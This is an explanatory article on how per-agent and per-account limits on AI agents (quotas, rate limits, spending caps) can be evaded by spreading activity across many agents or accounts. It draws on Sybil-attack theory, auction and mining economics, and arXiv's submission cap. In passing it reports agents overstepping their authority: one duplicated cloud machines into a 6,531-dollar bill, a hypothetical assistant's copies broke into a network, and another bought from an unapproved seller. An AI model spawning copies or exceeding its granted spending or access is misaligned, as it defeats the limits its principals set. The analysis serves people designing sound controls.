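# Evading per-agent limits by spreading activity across many AI agents or accounts

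## What limits on agents and accounts are, and what they are for

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes these steps as a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Agents now write software, answer customers and pay suppliers, using computing capacity and money, often with nobody watching each step. So the firms that run agents, and the services that receive their requests, set limits, such as a maximum number of requests per minute or dollars per day. A limit that is counted separately for each agent or account is a per-agent limit. Someone who can divide one activity among several agents or accounts may be able to keep each part under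 such a limit while the total goes well past it. This is usually called splitting.

### Instance, account, operator, principal

An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task and working memory. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare it to a process on a computer. The same program can run many times at once for different users, and each run has its own history. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) counts each run of a short-lived agent as a new instance, as well as every copy and every sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work).

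An account is the record a service uses to recognise a user or an agent and count their usage. The operator is whoever launches and runs the agents. The principal is the person or organisation the agents act for, and is accountable for what they do.

A firm might run fifty purchasing agents, each in charge of one category of supplies. The firm is the principal because it owes the suppliers their money. The operator might be one person in the procurement department or an outside contractor. The number of instances can change during the day, from fifty in the morning to two hundred by noon if each agent starts three sub-agents to compare quotes, and perhaps none by evening. The number of accounts depends on the setup. If all the agents share one login, a supplier sees a single customer, but if each has its own payment card, the card issuer sees fifty accounts. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their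 Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) reported that the finance company Mercury began giving agents their own company cards in August 2026.

A single deployment can involve one principal, one operator, either one account or fifty, and a number of instances that changes by the hour. A rule about "each user" could refer to any of these.

Tracing an agent back to its principal is itself a problem, which Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call "thin" identity in *How to Count AIs*. In their invented example, a household assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up the home internet connection. The copies consult other companies' agents, somebody's network is entered unlawfully, and three months later some of the agents involved no longer exist. Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", a technical link between an agent and a legal person, similar to a car's licence plate. *The 2026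 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out the same aim as a principle of traceable identity, under which it should be possible to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. Most limits in use today rely on much weaker identification.

### Three kinds of limit

A quota is the amount of something that a user may hold or consume. Google Cloud, which rents out computers and software, gives the example of a customer with a quota of 100 virtual machines of a certain type. If 99 are running and the customer asks for ten more, the request fails.

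A rate limit is a quota for a period of time. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard for announcing such limits, gives the example of a server that permits 100 requests a minute but no more than 1,000 a day. The daily limit restricts sustained use far more, since 100 requests a minute would add up to 144,000 a day.

A spending cap limits how much money an agent or account can spend. When Cloudflare (2026) announced in April that agents could buy its internet services through the payment company Stripe, it noted that Stripe by default lets an agent spend at most 100 dollars a month with any one provider. The difference between a rate limit and a spending cap matters for agents because the price of a request to a language model varies with the model and the amount of text. Ten requests to an expensive model can cost more than a thousand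 to a cheap one.

A daily limit can cover the period from midnight to midnight or the 24 hours before each operation. Cobo, a digital-asset firm, uses the second method in *Spend limits*. Several limits can also apply at once. In Cobo's example, a 400-dollar transfer is within the cap on single transfers but fails because the agent has nearly used up its 24-hour allowance.

### Whose use goes into which counter

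To enforce a limit, someone has to decide whose use is counted together. Polli and colleagues call each division of a server's capacity a partition, and the label that assigns a request to one a partition key. Servers may partition by user, application, resource or a combination of these. Their draft recommends that servers build the key only from information in the request. This lets a client predict which allowance it will use, but it also means that two agents of the same firm will be counted separately if their requests have no information in common.

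Cloudflare's AI Gateway, a service through which a company routes its requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, lets an administrator choose whether agents share a budget or each get their own. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* documentation explains that a rule consists of a dollar amount, a time window and, optionally, one or more "dimensions". With no dimension, all requests draw on one budget. If the administrator adds the label agent_id and picks the mode "split by value", each distinct identifier gets a separate budget. Another mode, "filter by value", applies the rule only to one named agent.

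If the purchasing firm has fifty agents, a single budget of 2,500 dollars a day and a limit of 50 dollars a day for each agent_id allow the same total spending. Each added agent raises the total under the per-agent limit but not under the single budget. The administrator chooses between the two in a settings menu, perhaps without noticing that the choice affects more than convenience.

The firm can have both, because the gateway checks every rule that applies before it forwards a request. If any rule is over budget, the gateway refuses the request with a standard "too many requests" error. Cloudflare's *Control AI costs with spend limits* (2026) gives as examples 200 dollars a day for each user, 10,000 dollars a day for the whole gateway, and 50 dollars a day for each user on a particular model. Google Cloud also sets quotas at several levels. Most apply to a project, and use in one project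 doesn't reduce another's allowance, but some apply to a whole organisation, as do many of the quotas that AI companies set for their customers. Google also limits how many projects one user can create, which limits how many separate allowances that user can create.

The gateway records the cost of a request only after the request is complete, so a burst of simultaneous requests can briefly push spending over the limit. The excess would be negligible for an agent that sends its requests one at a time, but it might be noticeable with fifty agents working at once.

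The other weakness is that the budgets rely on labels, which can be wrong. When Cloudflare (2026) introduced the budgets in June, it described a common situation in which a company's engineers all share one key to the models, so at the end of the month the company cannot tell who spent what. Accurate labels solve this, but the company's own application attaches them, and the gateway "trusts whatever it receives". A bug that generated a new agent_id at every restart would therefore create a new budget each time. Cloudflare's answer is to identify the employee behind each request through a login system and to issue each agent a named credential. This makes the label reliable but leaves open whether it is the right thing to count by.

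### The wording of a limit and its purpose

A limit might read "This agent may spend 50 dollars a day," but its purpose usually differs from its wording, and the people who set limits seldom write the purpose down.

Limits on agents are often meant to cap a loss. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes an operator who gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and told it to scan a hobbyists' computer network. The agent rented five large machines, then duplicated them all by reapplying its set-up template several times. The operator found out a day later, when the card was charged 6,531.30 dollars. The hobbyists estimated that a server costing five dollars a month could have done the job. A budget alert might not have helped much, because Amazon's budget tools rely on billing data that can lag by up to 24 hours. The operator needed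 a ceiling on the total bill, regardless of how many agents ran it up. In Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls*, a guide for companies whose agents pay in digital currency, the simplest such ceiling is the balance of the vault that funds the agent, which works without counting requests.

Other limits exist to share scarce capacity. Google Cloud says its quotas help keep access fair among customers and protect against overload. Other customers are affected when one takes more than its share, but it isn't obvious whether fifty agents should get fifty shares. A firm that pays for fifty seats might reasonably expect fifty people's worth of service, while running fifty agents through one paid seat takes capacity from other customers.

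A third purpose is to bring a person in when the stakes are high. Cobo's system holds any transfer above a review threshold until the owner approves it, and lets smaller ones through. Companies have long done something similar with their own staff. In a survey cited by PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), 57 percent of chief financial officers said they require two approvals or a confirming call for outgoing payments. The owner presumably wants to see any large commitment, whether it arrives as one payment or as eight. Software that checks each payment separately cannot detect a commitment that has been split up. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) criticizes Cloudflare's wallets for agents on this point, because their controls limit each payment but leave sequences of payments to the application built on top.

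In all three cases, the limit is meant to bound something larger than one agent's use (a principal's loss, a customer's share, or the size of a commitment), and the per-agent figure is a proxy for it. A per-agent limit exactly fits one common purpose, catching malfunctions. If one of the fifty purchasing agents gets stuck in a loop, its own budget stops it and lets the other forty-nine carry on. If the firm had only a single shared budget, the loop would stop all fifty.

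A single agent can also follow the wording of a limit while defeating its purpose. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines asking an agent to plan a family holiday for 5,000 dollars. The agent stays within the budget but books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. Wagman argues that a spending limit sets how much an agent may spend but not for what purpose, which requires a fuller instruction that she calls a mandate. The PYMNTS article on card rules gives a business example in which a company approves a renewal with a named supplier, but the agent finds a cheaper seller and buys from it instead. That purchase is under the limit but outside the agent's authority. Better counting would not have prevented either mistake. When spending is split, by contrast, the principal might have approved every single purchase but refused the total.

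### Why a limit, and not approval of each request

A person could approve everything an agent does, and this is still common for payments. In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, which introduced a wallet for agents from Stripe's Link service, Hill wrote that a person must review each spending request. The company planned to let people set spending limits and choose when agents could go ahead without approval. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* advertises a choice between approving each purchase and approving a budget. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, also requires approval for every purchase. Wagman expects that safeguard to disappear and thinks it should, because an agent that has to ask about every purchase is only a faster way to check out.

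There is also evidence that people judge requests less carefully when they have to approve many of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its users for permission before running most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. The testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. These caveats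 don't easily explain the fall from 17 to 5 percent, though, and someone who had to approve hundreds of small purchases by an agent would be in much the same position as the testers.

Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the whole plans it showed them and 3 percent of its single requests, which suggests they reviewed plans more carefully. The comparison is loose, because plans invite revision more than commands do. Still, it gives some support to budgets and review thresholds, which ask people for a few decisions that matter. A person decides on a sum once, in advance, and software holds the agent to it. Nobody reviews what happens under that sum, so it matters a great deal whether it covers the whole activity or only one agent's part.

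### The cost of one more agent

Per-head limits existed before AI agents. Companies give employees cards with monthly limits, which bounds total spending fairly well because the number of employees changes slowly and the finance department knows what it is. Adding an employee takes recruitment, a contract and a salary, and the company can discipline or sue the new employee.

Starting another instance of an AI agent takes one command. Arbel and colleagues write that this is "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity or manufacturing a corporate one. They did not measure the difference, and the number is a figure of speech, but the gap is real. They cite Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose maker advertises that it can direct a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents by itself. Such a system can increase the number of agents a hundredfold in the middle of a task without any person deciding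 that it should.

Someone still has to pay for the computing, and fifty copies that each do a day's work use roughly fifty days' worth of it. But an extra identity, along with the extra allowance it brings under a per-agent limit, costs almost nothing.

Accounts are harder to multiply than instances but easier to multiply than employees. Under an arrangement Cloudflare announced in April, an agent can open a Cloudflare account for its user, start a paid subscription and register a web address, and the user only has to give permission and accept the terms of service. That makes an account far easier to get than it was. But Stripe vouches for the user's identity, and if the user's email address already has a Cloudflare account, the agent gets access to that account. Any number of agents working for one user under one email address would therefore share an account.

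## When dividing work among agents defeats a limit

### N times c

If a limit allows each agent an amount c, a principal running N agents can use at most N times c in total. The per-agent limit therefore bounds the total only if something else bounds N. If the principal can add agents at will, the total has no maximum, and the limit just determines how many agents it takes to reach a given amount.

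When the fifty purchasing agents, each limited to 50 dollars a day, grow to 200 by starting sub-agents, the firm's possible spending rises from 2,500 dollars a day to 10,000, although nobody has changed the limit. To guarantee that the total never exceeds 2,500 dollars, an administrator would have to divide that total by the largest number of agents that could ever run. For 200 agents, that gives 12.50 dollars each, which is too little for many ordinary orders. On a day when only fifty agents ran, the firm could spend at most 625 dollars.

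Splitting also works only when the activity can be divided. Eight agents capped at 50 dollars each cannot split the purchase of a 400-dollar flight, because the seat is sold whole. A hundred agents can divide up a thousand documents to summarise, but if every step of a task depends on the one before, the extra agents mostly wait. Per-agent limits therefore work best against single large items and worst against large numbers of small ones, such as messages, routine requests and small purchases.

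### Identities, periods, transactions and providers

N times c describes splitting across identities. Most limits have other boundaries too, and someone can divide an activity across any of them.

A limit of 50 dollars a day lets one agent spend 1,500 dollars in a 30-day month. That works if the administrator wants to control the pace of spending, but not if the worry is a project's total cost. A smaller problem is that if the limit resets at midnight, an agent can spend 100 dollars within minutes by using one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after. Counting over the last 24 hours prevents this, but spending can still build up slowly.

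An agent can spend more under a per-payment limit by making more payments, and under a per-provider limit by buying from more providers. Stripe's default limit is 100 dollars a month per provider, so an agent that buys from six providers could spend 600 dollars a month while staying within the limit at each one.

When limits apply separately to each agent, provider, and day, the total allowed spending multiplies. Ten agents, each allowed 50 dollars a day at each of four providers, can spend 60,000 dollars in thirty days. The fix depends on how the activity is split. If it is split across periods or transactions, the party that enforces the limit already has the records and only has to add them up over a longer span. If it is split across providers, they need a common point, such as the card issuer, that sees all the payments. Splitting across identities is the hard case, because even a complete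 record of what every account did doesn't show which accounts belong together.

### When the parts get more than the whole

A limit can depend on what an identity brings, such as money or computing power. Let A(x) be the allowance for an identity that brings x. Someone who holds y + z can appear as one identity and receive A(y + z), or as two and receive A(y) + A(z). Splitting increases their total allowance when A(y) + A(z) is greater than A(y + z), and merging increases it when the sum is smaller. A rule that rewards neither must satisfy A(y) + A(z) = A(y + z) for all amounts. Since allowances are never negative, only proportional rules, A(x) = ax for some constant a, satisfy this.

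The table compares four rules, scaled so that a single identity bringing 100 units gets an allowance of 100 under each.

| Rule | One identity with 100 units | Ten identities with 10 units each |
|---|---|---|
| Flat: A(x) = 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Square root: A(x) = 10√x | 100 | 316 |
| Proportional: A(x) = x | 100 | 100 |
| Square: A(x) = x²/100 | 100 | 10 |

Among rules that never give a smaller allowance for more work, a flat allowance is the most vulnerable to splitting. Under any such rule, each of n parts gets at most the allowance the whole would have got, so splitting the work among n agents multiplies the total allowance by at most n. A flat allowance, which most per-agent limits use, always multiplies it by n.

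A price per unit is a proportional rule in which x is money. Fifty agents with one dollar each can buy exactly as much text from a language model as one agent with 50 dollars. The price alone does not cap how much a principal can buy, since a principal with more money can keep buying. The principal's total budget limits the spending, and that budget stays the same however many agents share it.

Real price lists are rarely purely proportional, though. If the first thousand requests are free, splitting multiplies that flat allowance. Splitting also lowers the bill when the rate rises with consumption, while a volume discount rewards merging, as when several small firms buy through one account. The amount x must also not grow when its owner divides it. Money meets this condition, but declared need doesn't, because each of ten agents can declare the whole need.

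### A uniqueness proof from Bitcoin

In the table, an identity's allowance depends only on what that identity brings. Often, though, a fixed amount is divided among users, so each user's share depends on everyone else's. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, proved that proportionality is singled out in that setting too. They studied Bitcoin, which pays a reward for each new block of transactions. Miners compete for the reward by using computers to guess the solution to a puzzle. The network identifies miners only by their public keys, so it cannot distinguish one miner with ten keys from ten miners.

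An allocation rule, in their terms, takes the list of the miners' computing rates and returns the expected reward of each, never negative, out of a total of 1. They ask which rules satisfy four axioms:

- Symmetry: if the miners change places in the list, their rewards change places with them, so names make no difference.
- Strong budget balance: the rewards add up to exactly 1.
- Sybil-proofness: if a set of miners with the same total rate or less takes the place of one miner, the set's total expected reward is no higher than that miner's was.
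- Weak collusion-proofness: if several miners merge into one, with at most their combined rate, and share the proceeds in proportion to their rates, at least one of them gains nothing.

The proportional rule, which Bitcoin uses, is the only rule that satisfies all four. If every miner has a rate of 1, symmetry and budget balance force equal shares. Suppose a miner with a rate of 5, in a network whose rates total 100, is split into five keys with a rate of 1 each. Earlier steps of the proof show that each key gets 1/100 of the reward. If the rule paid the undivided miner more than 5/100, the five keys would gain by merging, which violates collusion-proofness. If it paid less, the miner would gain by splitting, which violates Sybil-proofness. So the miner gets exactly 5/100.

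Under other rules, miners can gain by either splitting or merging. Suppose two miners each have a rate of 4, so each can expect half the reward, and one of them splits into four keys with a rate of 1 each. Under the proportional rule, its share stays at a half. If rewards are proportional to the square roots of the rates, its share rises to two thirds. If they are proportional to the squares, its share falls to a fifth, but four separate miners with a rate of 1 each could then raise their joint share from a fifth to a half by merging.

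Chen and colleagues also show that the result depends on miners' attitudes to risk. Bitcoin pays the whole reward to a single winner, so a small miner might wait years for it. If miners are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a guaranteed half of a prize to an even chance of the whole, then no rule that pays by lottery resists both splitting and merging unless it pays nothing. This is consistent with the fact that most miners join pools that share the winnings. The original result holds again if everyone instead receives a guaranteed fraction of the reward. Someone who sets quotas can usually give everyone a guaranteed share, because requests and computing time divide into small pieces, but if a service hands out access by lottery, applicants would have a reason to pool.

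### False names in auctions

Proportional shares suit a single resource that comes in identical units. Auctions of several different goods are harder, and the standard economics work on false identities began with them. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004) studied auctions that allow bids on combinations of goods in *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions*. A false-name bid is a bid submitted under an extra identity, such as a second email address. An auction is false-name-proof if each bidder's best strategy is to bid their true values under one name, whatever the others do.

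The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism allocates goods so that their total value is highest, and charges each winner the loss that its presence causes the other bidders. Without false names, no bidder can do better than to bid honestly. In one example with two goods, one bidder values each good at 7 and the pair at 14, while a rival wants only the pair and values it at 12. Bidding under one name, the first bidder wins both goods and pays 12, which is what the rival loses.

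Suppose instead that the first bidder bids 7 for one good under one name and 7 for the other under a second name. Both names win, and the mechanism bills them separately. Without the first name, the rival would win both goods, for a value of 12. With the first name present, the only other winner is the second name, with a value of 7, so the first name pays 12 − 7 = 5. The second name likewise pays 5, and the bidder gets both goods for 10 instead of 12. The bidder saves money because the mechanism treats the second name's gain as a benefit to somebody else and subtracts it when calculating the first name's payment.

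Yokoo and colleagues then proved that no auction of this kind can be false-name-proof and also always give the goods to those who value them most. The same numbers show why. If two separate bidders want one good each at 7, they should beat the rival's 12, and neither can be charged much more than 5, because a bid just above 5 would also have won. A single bidder who wants both goods at 7 each could pose as those two people, so the auction cannot charge that bidder much more than 10. Now suppose someone values the goods at only 5.50 each. That bidder should lose to the rival, but by claiming to value them at 7 each, can get goods worth 11 for about 10. Honest bidding is then no longer the best strategy, so no such auction can exist.

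A seller can stop buyers from gaining by using several names if it posts a fixed price for each good, because the price per unit doesn't depend on how many names a buyer uses. But some goods will then go unsold or to someone other than the buyer who values them most.

The original mechanism is also safe if a newcomer never adds more value to a large group of bidders than to a smaller group within it. The example breaks this condition because the second name adds nothing when only the rival is present, but raises the total from 12 to 14 when the first name is there too. The condition holds when the goods are identical and each further unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. Much of what agent limits ration fits this description, but an agent that needs a hundred machines at once or none at all does not value them this way.

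### The case for equal allowances

Under a proportional rule where x is money, a company with a thousand times a student's budget gets a thousand times the access. Public libraries, university computers and free trial accounts give everyone the same allowance partly to avoid that outcome. Pointing out that flat allowances are less efficient doesn't answer this objection, because the people who choose them already know they are giving up some efficiency.

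The conflict has no clever solution within the rule itself. If two people get the same although one brings ten times as much, then somebody who divides what they bring among ten identities must get more than before. Equal treatment of persons requires a count of persons, and a service that sees only accounts does not have one. (John Douceur's theorem on Sybil attacks, from 2002, concerns how hard such a count is to obtain without a central authority.)

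The conflict is less severe in practice. The quantity x can be something other than money, such as a company's number of employees. If the company's allowance is proportional to that number, running a thousand agents instead of ten gains it nothing, and only inventing employees would help. A service can also give everyone a small, equal free allowance and charge per unit above it. Somebody with many identities still gets the free allowance many times over, but the service can limit its loss on each one by making the allowance smaller.

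### What an extra identity costs

The analysis so far treats identities as free. Suppose instead that each one costs k, the allowance is c, and each unit of the allowance is worth v to the user. Under a flat rule, an extra identity is then worth its cost when vc > k.

If a service gives each account 1,000 free requests a month and sells further requests at one cent each, the free allowance is worth 10 dollars a month to anyone who would otherwise buy those requests. Someone who needs 20,000 requests a month can pay 190 dollars for the 19,000 that are not free, or open 19 more accounts. If each account costs 2 dollars to set up, the extra accounts cost 38 dollars, which the savings cover in about six days. At 30 dollars each, they cost 570 dollars, which takes three months to recover. A one-time registration cost therefore delays the savings from splitting but does not eliminate them, unless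 it exceeds everything the account will be worth before it closes. A monthly cost of more than 10 dollars per account would make splitting unprofitable from the start.

Under a flat allowance, each further identity is worth as much as the last, so anyone who profits from one extra account will open as many as they can use. Under the square-root rule in the table, each further identity adds less. If a unit of allowance is worth a dollar and a user splits the same 100 units among more and more identities, the second identity adds 41 dollars, the tenth 16 and the hundredth 5. If each identity costs 10 dollars, the user would stop at 25. A rule between flat and proportional therefore limits how many identities a user will open, but it is harder to explain.

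Honest users have to pay fees too. A monthly fee high enough to deter splitting has to match the value of the free allowance, so the allowance is no longer free to anybody. The problem is worse when some users value the allowance more than others. If 1,000 requests are worth 10 dollars to most people and 100 dollars to a few commercial users, a fee that deters the commercial users drives away the rest.

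A service needs a form of identity that is easy to get once but hard to get again. A passport check more or less meets this need, since an honest person already has one passport and would find it difficult to get another. Charging money does not, because the second payment is no harder to make than the first. Agent instances are the opposite of passports, since the first takes some setting up and the rest take almost none. The cost of their computing does not count towards k, because the principal would pay it whether one agent did the work or fifty.

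### Processes and connections

Operating systems had this problem decades ago. *A Fair Share Scheduler* (Kay and Lauder, 1988) describes a computer science department's main teaching computer, which served about 1,000 undergraduates and 100 staff. A scheduler decides which process (running program) gets the processor next. The standard Unix scheduler divided the processor fairly among processes, so users could get a larger share of the machine "simply by creating more processes". A student with ten processes competing against a student with one would get roughly ten elevenths of the processor.

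Their replacement, Share, divided processor time fairly among users. Every process has a priority number, and the process with the lowest number runs next. When a process runs, Share raises its number by an amount that grows with its owner's recent usage and with the number of processes the owner has active. If a user has ten active processes, each one drops ten times as far down the queue, and together they get about as much processor time as one would. Users could still create processes freely, but they no longer gained processor time by doing so.

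Share also dealt with splitting over time. Unix had given a student who had been using the machine heavily for two hours the same service as one who had just sat down. Share kept a record of each user's consumption that decayed with a half-life of three days, so heavy use on Monday still counted half as much on Thursday. Other installations used a half-life of several hours. The administrator could thus choose how long past use counted, whereas a daily cap resets at midnight.

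Kay and Lauder had also tried fixed allowances, and the problems they found apply to agents too. Weekly limits on connection time often locked students out just before a deadline while the machine stood nearly idle. They pointed out that if everyone's budget ran out, nobody could use the machine at all. Their Share scheduler had no such ceiling and slowed heavy users only to the extent that others wanted the processor. That makes it a good model for sharing capacity but a poor one for capping losses, because a runaway program on an idle machine could keep consuming indefinitely.

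Klamann reported in *Opportunity Scheduling* that users of the system at Los Alamos National Laboratory found it frustrating and unreasonably complex, and concluded that the underlying model did not suit interactive work. These complaints were about response times and do not show that users had found a way to multiply their shares.

The repair worked because it counted by account instead of by process, and users could create processes but not accounts. In a university department, administrators decided who had an account, and presumably each student had only one. Kay and Lauder also extended the idea to groups, so that independent organisations could share one Cray supercomputer in agreed proportions, regardless of how many users each had.

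Network connections have the same weakness as processes. When several connections compete for a crowded link, the congestion control in TCP, the internet's long-established transport protocol, tends to give each a similar rate. A program that opens ten connections can therefore take most of the link from a program with one. In *Flow Rate Fairness: Dismantling a Religion* (2007), the network researcher Bob Briscoe argued that fairness between connections means little when users can open as many as they like. He proposed judging fairness by the total congestion a user causes to others, across all connections and over time. That is harder to measure than a rate, and it requires the network to identify which connections belong to the same user.

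### arXiv's cap of two papers a month

In October 2026 arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them, introduced a flat cap on submissions in response to AI, and the total kept rising. Since October 1 each submitter may send in up to two papers per calendar month and have up to three under consideration at any time. Boboris (2026) announced the rule for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* and called it a stopgap. She explained that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. Monthly submissions had grown from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 papers had led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

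The purpose was to protect volunteer moderators' time. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a relatively small share of authors were taking up a disproportionate amount of that time by submitting many low-quality papers.

Each paper counts only toward the cap of the person who submits it. The day after the cap took effect, the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get around it by having different co-authors submit. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, reported that arXiv's guidance advises co-authors to coordinate who submits, and argued that a paper mill (a business that produces papers for sale) could do this just as well by rotating submitters. In the terms used above, c is two and N is the number of authors who have an account.

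Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 submissions in October, about 4 percent more than in September. These figures don't prove that authors divided their papers among submitters, because the total can rise under a per-person cap when more people submit. If arXiv applied its two-paper cap without exceptions, October's papers came from at least 21,076 submitters, and the rule doesn't limit how many people can submit. The totals also don't show how many of September's papers came from people who had submitted more than two. If there were few, even perfect compliance would hardly have changed the total.

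Submissions had nearly doubled in two years, growing by an average of a little under 3 percent a month. At that rate, October would have had about 41,500. The actual figure was somewhat higher, so there is no visible drop to explain, by splitting or anything else. But growth was probably faster in 2026 than in 2024, and submissions vary with the academic calendar, so one month of data isn't enough to tell whether the cap had a modest effect.

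Only the records of individual submissions could show whether authors were splitting their papers among submitters. If they were, papers by the same group would begin to arrive under different submitters in October, and frequent co-authors who had never submitted anything would suddenly start. arXiv has the data to check this. But the guidance invites collaborations to share the task of submitting, so a laboratory with three finished papers could legitimately produce the same pattern as a paper mill.

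arXiv had already raised the cost of a new identity. According to Gault, an academic email address used to be enough to register as an author, but since January new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one. In May arXiv also announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-generated work. The two measures support each other, since a ban costs little to someone who can easily register again. Neither does much about a group of real, already endorsed researchers who take turns.

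The cap may also push authors to merge papers instead of splitting them. arXiv had complained of "salami papers", in which researchers split one study into several articles. Because the limit counts papers regardless of length, an author with four thin results now has a reason to combine them into two longer papers. Moderators would probably welcome this, although longer papers take longer to check.

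Splitting submissions among accounts would not avoid a fee on each paper, but a fee would favour well-funded laboratories over students, which conflicts with the purpose of an open repository. Avasthi proposes asking for effort instead of money. Authors would attach the data, code and version history behind a paper, and submissions with such a trail would move faster. She argues that honest researchers produce this trail in the course of their work, while faking it for many empty papers would be much harder. If so, the effort would grow with the number of papers and not the number of submitters, so one person with forty papers would need as much in total as twenty people with two each. Faking a trail may not be hard, however, because agents that can write a paper overnight can also write code and plausible laboratory records. If inventing a trail takes no effort, the requirement would be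 as easy to evade as a limit on each account.

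## Sybil attacks: one actor posing as many

arXiv relies on established authors to identify genuine newcomers by endorsing them. Computer scientists have studied such arrangements for more than twenty years, mostly in connection with the Sybil attack, in which one actor presents many identities to a system that treats them as separate parties. The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), and ultimately from a 1973 book about a woman said to have many personalities.

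Douceur wrote about peer-to-peer systems, in which strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another. These systems copy a file to several machines so that one bad machine cannot corrupt it, or divide it among several so that none can read all of it. This works only if the machines are separate. If a user picks five machines by name and all five names belong to one person, that person holds every copy or fragment.

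### Entities and identities

Douceur distinguishes entities, the actual parties in a network, from identities, the names they present. An identity could be a short code derived from a cryptographic key. Its holder can reuse the code, and nobody else can forge it. Cryptography can therefore show that two messages came from the same identity, but not whether two identities belong to the same entity, because anyone can generate more keys.

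In the model, entities communicate over a shared broadcast channel. Correct entities follow the rules and present one identity each, while faulty ones may do anything their resources allow. Douceur deliberately made the setting easy for the defender by assuming that every message arrives within a fixed time and nobody can jam the channel. A defence that fails under these conditions is unlikely to do better on a real network. The model leaves out direct cables between machines because a cable to a particular machine already identifies it.

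An entity that must decide which identities to accept can learn about them from a trusted agency, its own tests, or other entities. Douceur asks what the entity can establish about them without the agency.

### Proving separate resources

Two identities can prove they are distinct only by doing something a single entity could not. Douceur considers tests of three resources. To test communication, an entity broadcasts a request and accepts only the replies that arrive within a short time. To test storage, it gives each identity a large, unique file that cannot be compressed and later asks for excerpts. To test computation, it gives each identity a puzzle that takes many guesses to solve but almost no time to check, much like those Bitcoin miners solve.

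Such tests limit an attacker only in proportion to its resources. Let ρ be the ratio of the attacker's resources to those of the weakest machine the system wants to admit. The attacker can present at least ρ identities, rounded down. For example, a machine with the capacity of a thousand laptops can pass any test that a thousand laptops could pass, and a test hard enough to prevent this would also exclude the laptops.

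The tests must also be simultaneous, or the attacker can pass one, free the resources and reuse them for the next. A laptop solving ten-minute puzzles one after another could gain 144 identities a day. Storage tests can partly avoid this, because the tester can keep asking for excerpts and drop any identity that fails. But the test has to fill most of a machine's storage, which leaves little room for useful work. Douceur notes that the test files could be useful data, encrypted differently for each identity.

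### Being vouched for

Testing every identity takes a lot of work, so a system might accept any new identity that q already accepted identities vouch for. An attacker who gets q identities accepted can then vouch for as many new ones as they like. If q is five, one attacker with the capacity of six laptops can do this. arXiv requires one endorser, so q is one, but unlike Douceur's system, it has a central operator that keeps records and could act against an author who endorsed a suspicious number of newcomers.

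Vouching can fail even if the attacker has only one laptop. Suppose a system has 1,000 honest members, requires ten vouchers, and lets each member test newcomers whenever it likes. The attacker divides the members into 100 groups of ten and presents a different identity to each group in turn. Each identity passes ten tests and collects its ten vouchers, so the attacker ends up with 100 accepted identities. A protocol that is safe when fewer than a third of its identities are dishonest would then be safe only if fewer than one in 300 of the entities behind them were dishonest.

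Without a central authority, members would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers required would have to exceed the number of attackers. Douceur calls these conditions unrealistic for a large system, a practical judgement that the lemmas alone do not prove. Bitcoin manages without an authority because, with proportional rewards, it doesn't need to count its members.

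### Authorities in the background

The authority can be an organisation other than a company that issues certificates. Douceur's example is CFS, a storage system that derived each machine's identity partly from its internet address. CFS therefore depended on ICANN, the organisation that oversees address allocation, whether or not its users thought about it. Douceur warned that a planned privacy feature for internet addresses, though unrelated to the system, would remove much of CFS's protection against Sybil attacks.

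AI services depend on email providers, telephone companies and card issuers in the same way. If a mail provider makes addresses easier to obtain, a free allowance for each address becomes a weaker limit, and the service that set it may not hear about the change.

### When the workers are real

A classic Sybil attacker fakes independence to win votes or reputation, or to hold every copy of a file. An operator who splits work among agents to get around a quota only needs several allowances. If a supplier set a puzzle for each of the fifty purchasing agents at the same moment, all fifty could solve it, because the operator pays for computing for each of them. The result would be accurate, since there are fifty workers, but they all have one principal. An operator who normally runs only five agents could also rent enough computing for fifty during the test. Resource tests are therefore weak evidence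 of how many principals there are.

Splitting a quota also doesn't require deception. The firm could tell the supplier that it owns all fifty accounts and still get fifty allowances if the limit applies per account. In a vote, discovering that fifty voters are the same person mostly solves the problem, since the organisers can count them as one. With a quota, the firm keeps its extra allowances after the discovery until someone changes the limit so that it no longer applies per account.

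The damage also grows differently in votes and quotas. A vote is safe until the attacker has enough identities to change the result, and then it fails completely. Under a quota, each extra account adds one more allowance, so a service offering a free trial loses a little capacity if it misses a few duplicates, and may reasonably accept that.

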